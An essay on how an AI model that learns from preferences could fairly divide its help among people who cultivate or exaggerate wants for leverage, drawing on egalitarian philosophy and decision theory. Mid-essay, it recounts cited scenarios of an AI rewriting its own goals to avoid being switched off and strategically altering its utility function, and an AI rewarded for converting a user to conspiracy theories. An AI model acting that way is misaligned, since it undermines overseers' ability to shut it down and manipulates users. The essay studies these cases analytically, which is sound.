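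Demanding more evidence won't necessarily help. A longer trial deters people who can't stand the activity, but it also gives everyone else more time to grow fond of it. Franklin and colleagues observed that people often come to like an activity after they start doing it. If the assistant makes Ana live as a family historian before it accepts her stated preference, she may develop the strong interest she had been exaggerating.

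It gets no help with her locked account either, since the lock isn't evidence of what she wants.

### Who can afford to be believed

β belongs to the person as much as to the system, because the same sacrifice matters more to some people than to others. If Ben looks after his father every evening, he can't spend 50 of them showing the assistant how much his own project means to him. The assistant might conclude that he cares less about it than Ana does about hers.

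Money creates the same difficulty. Suppose the assistant auctions an hour of its time. Ana has £200 a week to spare and Ben has £20. Each is willing to give up 5% of that, so Ana bids £10 and Ben bids £1. Fickinger and colleagues argue that when wealth is unequal, willingness to pay is a poor guide to how much someone cares, an objection they raise to voting systems in which people pay to express stronger preferences.

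A cost high enough to stop Ana from lying might also be too high for Ben when he is telling the truth. The assistant could adjust the cost to what each can spare, but it would have to find that out, and both would have a reason to seem poorer or busier than they are. Learning from things people would do anyway reduces the problem, because honest people then spend no extra time or money to be believed. The problem remains, though, because what people do anyway also depends on how much time and money they have.

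## The view that each person is owed a fair share, whatever they want

Checking what Ana will sacrifice for her wants no longer helps Ben once her passion for parish records is real, because the assistant then gives her more time. Philosophers who favour fair shares would say that wanting more time doesn't entitle her to more. On their view, the assistant owes Ana and Ben six hours each, and each may spend them on anything. Ana's passion still guides how she uses her own hours, but it gives her no claim on Ben's.

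### Louis and his plovers' eggs

The best-known case comes from *What Is Equality?*, by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981). A man named Louis deliberately develops refined tastes, until he needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to be as content as his neighbours are with ordinary food. Under equality of welfare, the view that everyone should be equally satisfied, his neighbours must pay for his claret. Dworkin thought Louis was free to acquire the taste, but that nobody else should have to pay for it.

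Kaplow (2006) points out in *Choosing Expensive Tastes* that under full equality of welfare, Louis gains nothing by his new standards, because the extra income only returns him to the level everyone else enjoys. He may even lose income under a rule that maximises total satisfaction, if each pound now does less for him than it would for others. Ana gained hours under the sum rule because her hobby made each hour matter more to her, but she would have lost some if it had only made her harder to please. With a fixed share, neither kind of hobby would affect how many hours she gets.

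Dworkin also describes people who differ in their standards rather than their wants. Jack and Jill have the same resources and health, and enjoy their days about equally. Jack thinks any busy, engaged life is worthwhile, while Jill has higher standards and thinks her life amounts to little. Dworkin sees no reason to move resources from Jack to Jill just because she would then rate her life slightly higher. An assistant that learned from satisfaction ratings and tried to equalise them would make that transfer.

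### Equal budgets

Dworkin's alternative is to equalise resources. He imagines shipwreck survivors auctioning everything on an uninhabited island, each with the same number of clamshells to spend. As *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* summarises it, the auctioneer keeps dividing the lots until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again. The result should pass the envy test, meaning nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own. Louis can spend all his clamshells on claret, but he can't complain about a neighbour's larger pile of ordinary food, because he could have bought that instead. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2019), a set of course notes, calls this a surprising argument, since people usually think of markets as a source of inequality.

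Equal budgets give people equal hours when an assistant offers only one kind of hour, but they also allow people to trade when it offers two. Say the assistant has twelve daytime hours, when it can ask questions and get answers, and twelve overnight hours, when it has to work alone. An overnight hour is worth 1 to both Ana and Ben. A daytime hour is worth 4 to Ana and 2 to Ben. Ana and Ben have 90 tokens each.

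The hours sell out at 10 tokens for a daytime hour and 5 for an overnight one. Ana spends all her tokens on nine daytime hours. Ben, for whom both kinds are equally good value at these prices, buys the other three daytime hours and all twelve overnight hours. The table compares this allocation with giving each of them half of everything, and with an auction in which Ben falsely claims that a daytime hour is worth 3 to him.

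| | Ana gets | Ben gets | True value to Ana | True value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half of everything each** | 6 day, 6 night | 6 day, 6 night | 30 | 18 |
| **Honest auction** | 9 day | 3 day, 12 night | 36 | 18 |
| **Ben exaggerates** | 8 day | 4 day, 12 night | 32 | 20 |

Giving each person half of everything also passes the envy test, but the auction makes Ana better off without making Ben worse off. The last row shows that equal budgets are not strategyproof. By pretending to share Ana's preference for daytime, Ben raises the price of what she buys and lowers the price of the overnight hours he buys in bulk. He would do equally well if he actually acquired the preference.

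Ben can do only limited damage, though. Since 180 tokens buy everything, Ana's 90 can always buy half of everything, whatever Ben claims to want, so she never has to accept less than 30. Under the sum rule, a determined exaggerator could take nearly all the time. In an auction with thousands of bidders, one person's claims would hardly move the prices. Sobel's bargaining results showed that even outright misreporting can sometimes lead to an equal-income division.

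### Tastes that nobody chose

John Rawls argued that people can be held responsible for making do with a fair share of all-purpose goods, such as income, because they have some part in forming their wants. He compared a man satisfied with milk, bread and beans to one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes, and held that the second man is not owed a larger share. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, observes that this argument is hard to reconcile with Rawls's view of hard work. Rawls thought it impracticable to reward effort, because people's capacity for it depends partly on luck, and nobody can separate the effort due to luck from the effort they are responsible for. If people earn no reward for effort they are partly responsible for, it is hard to see why they should bear the full cost of tastes they are only partly responsible for.

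Cohen agrees that others needn't pay for Louis's claret, but only because Louis chose to develop the taste. In another of Cohen's examples, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul could afford to fish, but he hates it and could not have helped hating it. Their shares pass the envy test, because Paul doesn't want anything Fred has, but Cohen would still subsidise Paul's photography.

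*Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* recounts that several egalitarians thought Dworkin had confused the distinction between resources and welfare with the distinction between luck and choice. Richard Arneson proposed that people should have equal opportunities for welfare, so that they bear the consequences of wasting their chances but not of bad luck. Cohen's version also counts resources and abilities, so a man who has lost the use of his legs should get a wheelchair even if he is as cheerful as Tiny Tim.

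A preference learner could easily put someone in Paul's position. If Ben writes in Welsh, and the assistant takes twice as long to draft in Welsh as in English, Ben's six hours will produce half as much text as Ana's. He chose neither his first language nor the assistant's training data.

Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, sets out two replies that Dworkin later made to Cohen. One is that nobody fully chooses their tastes. Louis chose to cultivate his palate, but he did so because of convictions about good living that he never chose. If people should pay only for what they chose, Louis shouldn't pay either, and Cohen's view leads back to equality of welfare. This reply seems too quick, because Cohen had already said that choice comes in degrees, and that someone who knew more about the consequences has less cause for complaint.

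Dworkin's main reply is that the origin of a taste doesn't matter if its owner endorses it. People who find Mozart more intriguing than hip-hop don't think it was bad luck to end up with that opinion. Dworkin would make an exception for tastes that people would rather not have, as when a man can't bear tap water but admits there is nothing wrong with it. Clayton supports the reply with a case of two football fans, David and Michael. Michael acquires a taste for cricket, which costs more, and his satisfaction falls. But he welcomes the change and thinks his life is now better than David's, so it would be odd for him to ask David for compensation.

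But people can be glad they have a taste and still regret what it costs them. Cohen gives the example of people who love Alban Berg's music and wouldn't give up that taste, but regret how expensive the music is to hear. Dworkin answered that other people's tastes, which help to set prices, are part of the background against which we judge what is fair. That answer has some force for Paul, whose hobby is expensive because few people share it, but less for Ben, whose problem is partly a developer's decision about what to train on. The assistant could measure Ben's share in finished pages instead of hours, though it would then need a view about which differences in the time people's work takes deserve this treatment.

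Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, explains that Cohen later went further and favoured compensating even people who chose an expensive taste, provided they developed it because they judged it valuable. Refusing would mean asking them to give up something deep in them. Only chosen tastes that express no such judgement, perhaps like Cohen's own liking for Diet Coke, would not be compensated.

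On Knight's reading, the judgement has to come before the taste, which appears to rule out Ana, who saw nothing special in family history until it promised her more hours. But Knight argues that this restriction can't be defended. Anyone who deliberately acquires a taste judges that doing so is worthwhile, and asking them to act against that judgement seems no more reasonable when it concerns something other than the taste itself. Ana judged that the extra hours were worth the evenings. If that is enough, she qualifies along with nearly everyone else, and Cohen's position comes close to the equality of welfare he set out to replace, so people could again gain by cultivating wants.

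### Urgent wants

Six hours each is still too few for a housemate who is ill and needs ten. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, offers a way to help that person without giving more to everyone with a strong desire. He distinguishes how strongly someone wants a thing from how urgent their claim to it is. A man might go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but that doesn't mean others have as strong a duty to help with the monument as to help feed him.

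Scanlon's account also covers Ana and the neighbour who took up family history by accident. He thought it made no difference to a person's claim whether an interest came from a conscious decision or a series of chance encounters. Either way, the person could easily have gone without it, so it is peripheral from an objective standpoint, however much it means to them. The assistant can then treat Ana and her neighbour alike without investigating either. Cohen disagrees and would treat someone more favourably if they had developed an expensive interest without realising it. Scanlon conceded that the reasons for using objective standards of urgency seem inconclusive and possibly circular, even though we all appear to use them.

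Someone still has to decide how much extra an urgent need deserves. For disabilities, Dworkin asks how much insurance people would buy if they had equal resources and knew the overall risks, but not who would be unlucky. An AI service could use the same test. Suppose thousands of users get twelve hours a week each, and in any week each has a one in ten chance of an illness that leaves them needing twenty. Bringing everyone who falls ill up to twenty would take about 0.89 hours from each user's share. If well-informed people would accept that arrangement, the service can hold back that much and give it to whoever falls ill.

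If needs earn extra hours and tastes don't, people have a reason to turn their tastes into needs. Ana could ask her doctor to write that family history is essential to her recovery from anxiety. This might be an exaggeration, or it might have become true. Ben could let the assistant write all his letters until he can no longer manage without it. Kaplow notes that people with insurance tend to take less care, and might even take less care to avoid acquiring expensive tastes by accident. Some cases are unclear even when everyone is honest. Cohen mentions people who need far more heating than others to feel ordinarily warm. Dworkin's theory treats this as an expensive taste, but most of us would probably call it a need.

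Still, Ana has much less room to manipulate a learner that responds only to a list of urgent needs than one that responds to every want. She has to produce something that looks like illness or hardship, and most hobbies don't look like either.

### One agent for each person

Ana and Ben could each have an agent instead of sharing one assistant, and the two agents could negotiate for them. The 2010 forum proposal was a version of this, with an equal lottery for control as the fallback.

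People with an equal chance in the lottery can still have unequal bargaining power. A critic on the forum noted that an agent's power may also depend on the values it has to serve. In the example where Ana's first few hours satisfied her so well, Nash bargaining gave her only four hours out of twelve, and she would do no better with a loyal agent. Another critic doubted that powerful people would accept a scheme that took away their advantages. Designers could protect weaker bargainers by making an equal division the fallback instead of a lottery. Ana and Ben would then each own six hours, and their agents could make only trades that suited both.

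The forum's own safeguard against threats was a floor under each agent's utility scale, set at the value of the lottery. Take the case where every hour is worth 1 to both people, which makes a half chance of all twelve hours worth 6. Ana's agent demands nine hours and threatens that, if it doesn't get them and then wins the lottery, it will wipe Ben's files. Ben would rate that outcome at −20. Without a floor, refusing is worth this much to him:

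½ × 12 + ½ × (−20) = −4

His agent would do better to accept the three remaining hours. But with a floor, losing the files counts as 6, so refusing is worth ½ × 12 + ½ × 6 = 9, and the agent turns down the demand.

The threat has failed, but now the agents can't compromise. Losing the lottery peacefully also counts as 6, although the loser gets nothing. Each agent therefore values the lottery at 9 and won't accept fewer than nine hours. Together they need eighteen hours and have only twelve, so they gamble, and either Ana or Ben gets nothing. Making the owners more cautious doesn't solve the problem. If both have square-root utility, each agent won't accept fewer than 6.75 hours, and the total of 13.5 is still more than twelve.

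The designers could apply the floor to each option's average value instead of to single outcomes. Ben's agent would then give the same rating, 6, to the peaceful lottery, the lottery with the threat attached and an offer of three hours. It would have no reason to give in to the threat, but also no reason to refuse a terrible deal or protect his files.

The floor fails because it changes what the agents care about, while the problem is what they are able to do. It would be better to stop whoever wins the lottery from carrying out threats, perhaps through the supervising process already in the forum proposal. Refusing would then actually be worth 6 to Ben. The supervisor would have to distinguish threats from the ordinary use of power, which may be hard. Ana's locked account would also still work wherever refusing to agree leaves both sides worse off.

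### Agreed roles and imagined agreements

Another way to keep people's wants from entitling them to more is to hold the assistant to standards set for its role. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. Many human roles work this way. For example, a librarian may apply the same six-book limit to everyone, however much they love reading.

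Getting everybody to agree takes time. Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest that an AI could approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach, using shortcuts that trade some accuracy for speed. It might apply an existing rule to familiar questions and save more laborious reasoning for new or serious ones.

Whether this keeps leverage out depends on whom the AI imagines at the table. If it predicts how Ana and Ben would bargain as they are, it will reproduce the advantages that real bargaining gives. Ana might take out a subscription to a private assistant that would give her three hours if the talks broke down. With a value of 1 for each hour, the Nash solution then maximises

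(x − 3) × (12 − x)

Ana gets 7.5 hours and Ben gets 4.5. Her needs haven't changed, but she now has less to lose by walking away. If the simulation included her locked account or her cultivated passion, she would gain from those too.

Contractualists, who judge rules by whether people could agree to them under suitable conditions, usually try to exclude such advantages. Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are. Ana couldn't hold out for her hobby there, because she wouldn't know she had it. Scanlon later proposed looking for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and an assistant could ask whether Ana could reasonably reject six hours.

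That is difficult to answer without already knowing what her fair share is. Dworkin made a similar point about regret. He considered a version of equality on which people should have equally little to regret, and saw that it could count only reasonable regrets, since anyone might regret not having supernatural powers or most of the world's wealth. But people can reasonably regret lacking resources only if they were entitled to them, so the theory can't be used to find a fair distribution without first assuming one. The same seems true of reasonable rejection. A simulated agreement can show what a view of fair shares implies in an unfamiliar case, but it probably can't supply the view.

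Agreed standards don't stop gaming either. If the household agrees that work with a deadline comes first, Ana will arrange to have more deadlines. She may also have pushed for that rule because she expected to have more of them than Ben.

### When there is nothing to divide

Some decisions can't be split into shares. The assistant either tells Ben what Ana has been asking it or keeps her requests private, and either choice applies to both of them. A company that runs one model for millions of people can let each user choose the tone of the model's answers, but not whether the model will help someone else build a weapon.

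Taking turns works for small matters such as the temperature of the house. For larger ones, people could have equal votes, though a minority can still lose every time. Or the assistant could give everyone the same number of tokens to spend across many decisions. Ana could put most of hers into privacy and have less say about everything else, so strong preferences would count for more, but nobody could give every decision that much weight. People would still be tempted to hide what they want, however. If Ana and Ben both want the assistant to subscribe to a newspaper archive, each has a reason to feign indifference and let the other spend tokens on it.

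Equal shares also depend on who is counted. If Ana opens a second account under a false name, the assistant counts three people and gives each four hours, so Ana gets eight, the same as she got by locking her account. An identity check would catch the false account, but it wouldn't catch Ana inviting a cousin to move in, because the cousin is a real person who really wants help with the family tree and is entitled to four hours of her own.

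## The view that preferences adopted for leverage should be discounted

Fixed shares remove Ana's reason to cultivate a want, but they also remove the extra help that a strong want could bring to someone who never planned to have it. A learner could instead keep giving more help for stronger wants, except those that people adopted to get that help. Ana would then get nothing extra for her parish records, while a neighbour who became interested in family history by accident would still get extra help.

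### Cutting one link

The exception needs a test, and the obvious one is counterfactual: the assistant should serve what a person would want if they had expected it not to respond to the change. Ana's case is a causal chain that starts with her belief that keener people get more time:

expected response → want → report → hours

Strategyproof rules and costly choices both address whether people report what they actually want. The counterfactual test addresses an earlier step, where people's expectations about what they will get shape what they want. The assistant considers what Ana would want if she had the same history and temperament but believed her hours would stay the same no matter what she wanted, and it divides the time accordingly.

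Suppose the assistant tries to meet the same proportion of each person's needs. Ana now needs 24 hours and Ben needs 12, so if their current needs count, she gets eight hours and he gets four. Under the test, Ana's need counts as 12 hours, which is what she would need if she had never taken up family history, so they get six each. If Ben shared the assistant with the neighbour instead, the neighbour would get eight hours, because she would have needed 24 either way. Scanlon thought the origin of an interest made no difference to a person's claim, but on this view it reduces Ana's share by two hours a week.

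The test should change only Ana's belief about her share. The imagined Ana must still believe that the assistant can search parish records, because otherwise the test would exclude every preference that a new tool makes possible. For example, someone may start writing to cousins in Poland because the assistant can translate the letters, and nobody would call that leverage.

A simpler test is to ask whether someone would drop the hobby if the assistant stopped rewarding it. This can identify people who are pretending, but Ana now loves the records and would keep the hobby anyway.

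Motives are usually mixed, so the answer may be a probability. If there is a 70% chance that Ana would have taken up family history anyway, perhaps because her grandmother had just died, her expected need is 0.7 × 24 + 0.3 × 12 = 20.4 hours, and she gets about 7.6 hours. Nobody can observe what the imagined Ana wants, and it is an empirical question whether a learner could infer it.

As with fixed shares, the discount need only apply to how many hours Ana gets, not to how she spends them. An assistant that insisted on serving her old interests would make her worse off without helping Ben.

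The locked account fits the test badly, because it involves no new want to discount. If the assistant offers Ana six hours anyway, the account rejects the offer, and she and Ben both get nothing. Disregarding the lock therefore hurts Ben, whom the assistant meant to protect, whereas disregarding a cultivated want hurts only Ana. The case for disregarding locks has to rest on how people will behave once they know that locks don't work.

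### Three precedents

Philosophers have long doubted that every want should count just because someone has it. Jon Elster's work in the early 1980s began with Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences, and asked why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice when a lack of options has shaped those wants. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping grapes from a fox who doesn't want them.

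Ben was in the fox's position when months of getting four hours led him to need only eight. Elster's complaint and the leverage test both compare what a person wants with what they would have wanted in other circumstances, but they change different circumstances. Elster would ask what Ben would want if he had had better options, and the answer is 12 hours. The leverage test leaves his need at eight, because he didn't lower it to influence anyone.

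Elster also judged deliberate changes in preferences more favorably. The fox's desires adapt without its awareness, whereas a person who sets out to reshape their own desires is planning their character, which may be quite rational. Ana planned her change, so Elster's work does not support the verdict against her, though it does support the idea that origins can matter.

In 1986, Robert Goodin gave the name "laundering" to cleaning up preferences before acting on them. He defended it by arguing that our reasons for counting people's preferences at all can also be reasons for leaving some of them out. He distinguished filters on what goes into a decision from filters on what comes out, such as rights that no majority can override. The leverage test is a filter on inputs, whereas a guarantee that Ben never gets fewer than six hours would be a filter on outputs.

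Harsanyi's exclusion of sadism and envy is the best-known example of laundering preferences, but it depends on what a person wants, not on how they came to want it. Harsanyi would ignore a man's preference for cruelty even if the man had learned it as a child, through no fault of his own.

### Refusal as a policy

The argument from deterrence comes from decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine a blackmailer with a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has a program that will publish the secret, and once it is running, it stops only if the victim pays $1,000. She predicts people perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay.

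A victim who compares the two losses after the letter arrives will pay, so a blackmailer who foresees this will send it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the victim should choose as though her decision also determined what the blackmailer predicted. If she would refuse, the blackmailer foresees that and never starts the program. They think she should refuse even after receiving the letter, and even if the blackmailer occasionally makes mistakes. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. They accept that the unlucky refuser loses $1,000,000, because "it's advantageous to be the kind of agent that makes such decisions". At error rates above 0.1%, refusing costs more on average than paying, so she should pay.

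Yudkowsky put the principle more generally in a remark that opens the forum thread *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*. He wrote that an agent gains from being able to respond to offers of trade, but that "it doesn't benefit from building into itself a capacity to respond to threats".

Under this policy, the assistant would never accommodate a lock and would tell Ana and Ben so in advance. If the assistant does accommodate locks, both have a reason to use them. When each locks a third of the time, their locks sometimes collide, and the household gets an average of 10.7 hours out of twelve. If Ana and Ben know the assistant will refuse, neither gains by locking, and they can use all twelve hours except in weeks when somebody locks anyway. Refusal gives the household more time if somebody locks in fewer than one week in nine.

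In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin describes a less wasteful version, which he takes from a novel by Yudkowsky. Two children split twelve sweets. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or leaves them both with nothing. If the first child demands seven and the second thinks six each is fair, the second accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. The first child then averages slightly less than six sweets and would have done better to ask for six.

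By the same reasoning, the assistant could give in to Ana's demand for eight hours slightly less than three-quarters of the time. She then gains nothing by locking, and if she locks anyway, the household loses an average of about three hours instead of twelve. The policy is now better than a free-for-all unless locks occur in more than four weeks out of nine.

A similar compromise is possible for wants that people cultivate. If acquiring the hobby was as bad for Ana as losing one hour a week, the assistant could give her up to seven hours without leaving her better off, by her old standards, than if she had not acquired it. This is a reason to discount such wants rather than ignore them.

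A policy of discounting preferences adopted for leverage has to distinguish threats from ordinary bargaining. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, doubt that this is easy. They ask how someone who looks like a blackmailer because he won't accept less than $80 out of $100 differs from someone who holds out for $50, or from a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95.

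Contributors to the discussion of Samin's post suggested looking at what a person loses by refusing. The barista keeps the coffee because giving it away would leave him worse off, whereas Ana's lock would deprive her of six hours she would like to have. This doesn't settle the case where Ana broods on fairness until she would sincerely rather have nothing than seven hours, because she then turns down seven for her own sake, just as the barista does. One contributor dealt with this case by also counting as threats the demands of anyone whose preferences somebody shaped in order to influence the other side. Applying that definition requires the counterfactual test, so a policy of refusing threats still depends on it.

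### When the change has already happened

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the recommendation to refuse to pay blackmailers is insane if you could escape ruin by paying one dollar, once. People who refuse may receive fewer blackmail letters, but you have already received one, so, as Schwarz puts it, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

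Ana's situation is similar, because nothing the assistant gives her this week can undo the months in which she developed her passion for parish records.

But Schwarz stipulates that the victim will never face a similar choice, so refusing can't deter anyone. An assistant in a shared house will face one next week, and a company whose assistant serves millions faces thousands every hour. Refusing Ana affects what she and Ben do next. The objection still fully applies to people who changed their preferences before they could have known the policy. Nothing the assistant does now could have deterred them, and leaving them with an unmet craving as an example to others would be hard to defend.

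It also matters how many people make the same demands innocently. A contributor to the *Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma* thread considered a game in which two players get 10 each if they cooperate, a player who gives in to extortion gets 2, and both get −100 if a threat goes wrong. A player who always gives in meets only extorters and gets 2. A player who always refuses gets 10 against deliberate extorters, because they give up, but −100 against players who would make the same demand regardless. Refusing is the better policy if fewer than about 7.3% of players would make the demand regardless.

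Mistakes about wants do much less harm. If the assistant wrongly decides that the neighbour took up family history for leverage, she gets six hours instead of eight and the other two go to Ben. The policy can therefore tolerate a much higher error rate, though the neighbour may reasonably resent losing hours because other people scheme.

A critic of Samin's post pointed out that the deterrence argument also applies to the threatener, who gains, just as the target does, by fixing a policy that ignores what the other side does. Ana could make a habit of locking her account without reading the assistant's policy. An assistant that deals with many people over many years is probably better placed to hold out than she is, but that advantage comes from its position, and a large enough group of users might have it instead.

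People will also disagree about which demands are excessive. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that we have no strong reason to expect even advanced AI systems to agree on what counts as a fair demand if they make commitments while uncertain about one another. If Ana sincerely thinks eight hours is fair, she and the assistant may each believe they are resisting an unfair demand.

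### Strategic changes that harm nobody

In the same paper, Miller and colleagues argue that an advanced AI could gain by altering its own utility function. Normally it wouldn't want to, since a system that aims to make paperclips will make fewer if it starts caring about something else. It has a reason to change only if it expects the change to serve its old goals. This usually requires that how other agents treat it matters and that they can at least partly observe what it wants. For instance, an agent that visibly can't bear to receive less than 80% of a sum will probably get that much, unless it meets another agent of the same kind.

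Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, worry that people will choose preferences for leverage when they set up AI agents to bargain for them, and that this could start a race to the bottom that destroys what the agents were bargaining over. The counterfactual test is easy to apply here. If Ana gives her agent a strong aversion to anything under eight hours, the aversion is the agent's, and the household's assistant can go by what Ana herself wants.

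Miller and colleagues also describe a case where the test gives a much worse answer. The programmers of a paperclip-making AI become frightened and consider switching it off. A promise to behave wouldn't reassure them, because the AI would have no reason to keep its word once it was safe. So it rewrites itself to care about their wishes as much as about paperclips, and lets them check. It makes this change only because it expects them to respond by leaving it on. If they discounted its new concern for that reason, they would treat it as caring only about paperclips and switch it off. An AI that foresaw this would have no reason to become less dangerous. People do something similar when they train themselves to hate breaking promises because others prefer to deal with reliable people. An assistant would be wrong to treat them as unreliable just because they first became honest to help their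 careers.

A more unusual example is the surrogate goal, which Tobias Baumann describes in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Alice fears that someone will threaten to kill her unless she hands over money, so she makes herself care more about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across than about staying alive. If the plan works, extorters will threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice pays as often as she would have before, but she survives if a threat is carried out. Baumann thinks this change would be hard for people and more practical for AI systems, though he mentions some people's fury at flag burning as a possible human counterpart.

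Alice would have no feelings about spheres if she had expected nobody to respond to those feelings, so the test discounts them. An extorter who applied the test would go back to threatening her life, which is the danger she changed herself to avoid.

Baumann wants surrogate goals to leave threats exactly as attractive as they were. If Alice's change made extortion less profitable, extorters might punish her by targeting what she originally cared about. If it made extortion more profitable, she would lose more money. The goal may also be unstable, because once Alice dreads platinum spheres, she has a reason to adopt another surrogate goal. But if the goal works as he intends, it leaves nobody with less than before.

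### The workers' anger

Suppose a firm uses an AI to set wages, and the AI learns from the staff what they would accept. The staff earn £10 an hour and are used to it. Comparable work elsewhere pays £14, which most people would call fair. The workers start holding meetings where they tell one another how badly the firm treats them and practise standing together, until they would really rather strike than work for less than £14. They do this because they expect the AI to notice, much as Schelling's union officials stirred up their members before a negotiation.

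If the workers had expected no response, most would have stayed resigned, so the test discounts their anger and puts the wage at £10. Their resignation passes the test, since nobody becomes resigned to gain leverage. An AI that applied the test consistently would count the wants that a bad deal had produced and discount those that might have corrected it. Other groups with little power would face the same problem, because anger and solidarity are often their only way to get others to listen.

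If the workers had talked themselves into demanding £40, far fewer people would take their side, even though the demand would have the same origin. This suggests that we object to Ana taking more than her due, and that her motive matters less than it first seems. Alice's sphere and the reformed promise-breaker also support this conclusion, since both changes are strategic but take nothing from anyone.

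In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld makes a similar distinction for agents who never meet but reason alike. He advises them not to pull their societies' values towards their own, because agents with opposite values will reason the same way and cancel the effect. He allows an exception where a society's values lie far from the average of all the parties' values and pulling would bring them closer to it. The workers' case resembles this exception because they are making a lopsided arrangement more even, whereas Ana is tilting an even one in her own favour.

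But if the only fault is taking too much, the neighbour who took up family history by accident is as much of a problem for Ben as Ana is. Motive still matters for deterrence, because discounting Ana's want gives others a reason not to copy her, whereas discounting the neighbour's deters nobody and leaves her with a craving she didn't plan. An assistant could therefore discount a want only if the person adopted it for leverage and it would bring them more than a fair share. Ana would lose her extra hours, the neighbour would keep hers, and the workers would get their £14. But the assistant would then need an account of fair shares as well as motives, and Ben would still lose two hours to the neighbour.

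### How far back to go

Ana is unusual only in having planned it. Schwarz observes that a man proud enough to ruin himself rather than pay would rarely be blackmailed, and that caring about other people can secure their cooperation in much the same way. He suggests that evolution may have given us such feelings for this reason. The sellers in Heifetz and colleagues' model also acquired a profitable taste without anyone intending it. Upbringing probably shapes preferences in a similar way, since children learn early which kinds of distress bring an adult to help. If the assistant had to set aside everything people want because others respond to it, it might have to discount pride, loyalty, the wish for respect and a good part of love, which would leave hardly anything recognisable as Ana.

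The wording of the test suggests one limit on which wants to discount. The test concerns what the person expected, and evolution has no expectations, so only wants that people cultivated on purpose would lose weight. But people can also cultivate wants in others. Ana could raise a daughter to be very hard to please, and the daughter's demands would pass the test because the daughter never planned them. Union officials could likewise use speeches to cultivate demands in members who don't know why the speeches are so stirring.

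Undoing only deliberate changes also leaves open which of them to undo. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip-maker and a thumbtack-maker agree that both will value the two products equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The paperclip-maker ends up hating paperclips, even though each change was an improvement by the values it held at the time. An assistant could undo only the latest change, which would restore the paperclip-maker's liking for both products, or undo both changes, which would restore its original goal. The same choice arises with people who have changed their own preferences several times, usually with no clear line between one change and the next.

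Another possibility is to weight each person's claims as they stood on a fixed date, such as the day the assistant arrived. Oesterheld uses an example to argue for settling weights early. Two people will soon control a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. Each prefers a different flavour, and likes it twice as much as the other one. Each person can send themselves one portion or send the other person 1.2. If they settle the weights before they know the flavour, all the cake goes to whoever likes it more, and each can expect 2.2 units of satisfaction. If they wait until they know the flavour, and then choose weights that let both of them gain, each can expect only 1.8. People also have no reason to cultivate preferences for leverage when they don't yet know which ones would benefit them.

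A fixed date would preserve whatever was unfair on that day, including the workers' resignation to £10. It also makes no allowance for ordinary changes in people's lives, such as having children or falling ill. And if the company announced the date in advance, people would try to change their wants before then.

The assistant could instead discount only the wants that people developed in response to learners like itself, and accept those already shaped by families, employers and evolution. This rule would apply to Ana but leave nearly everyone's pride and loyalty alone. It works best while such assistants are new. A child who has grown up with one may have no earlier wants for it to go back to, because its responses are part of her upbringing.

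## The view that an AI should serve the person's reflective self

The last of the six views holds that an assistant should serve the preferences a person would endorse if she had full information, time to think and nobody to outmanoeuvre. This view can apply even to a child who has grown up with an AI that learns from her. She may have no earlier preferences to return to, but she can still decide which of her current ones she endorses.

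The view does well with people who have learned to want too little. The leverage test left Ben's need at eight hours, but if Ben understood what months of getting only four had done to him, he would probably say he could use twelve. The staff who had got used to £10 an hour might decide on reflection that £14 was fair, without first having to stir one another up.

### Four versions of one person

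*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

Most alignment methods give each person one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, so Alice can score the same meal differently in January and in June. Someone then has to choose which scores count. The researchers compare eight ways of choosing, four of which correspond to the versions of a person that an assistant might serve.

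| Whose judgement counts | What the assistant does for Alice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alice at the start | Refuses the fast food | Holds people to wants they have outgrown |
| Alice at each moment | Orders it once she wants it | Rewards an AI for making her easier to please |
| Alice at the end | May soothe her health worries early on, since she will look back contented | Does the same, and ignores every earlier objection |
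| Alice on reflection | Whatever an informed Alice would favour | Somebody must decide who that Alice is |

In another example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first showing at −100, but it converts him, and he scores each later one at +100. If his score at each moment counts, the AI's total is positive from the third showing onwards. Ana's evenings with the parish records produced a net gain in the same way, once she had come to enjoy them.

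Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which the AI may act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it often leaves the AI with no permitted action. The rule would also do little for Ben if the household adopted it for everyone. A split of eight hours to four would pass, because Ben is better off with four hours than with no assistant.

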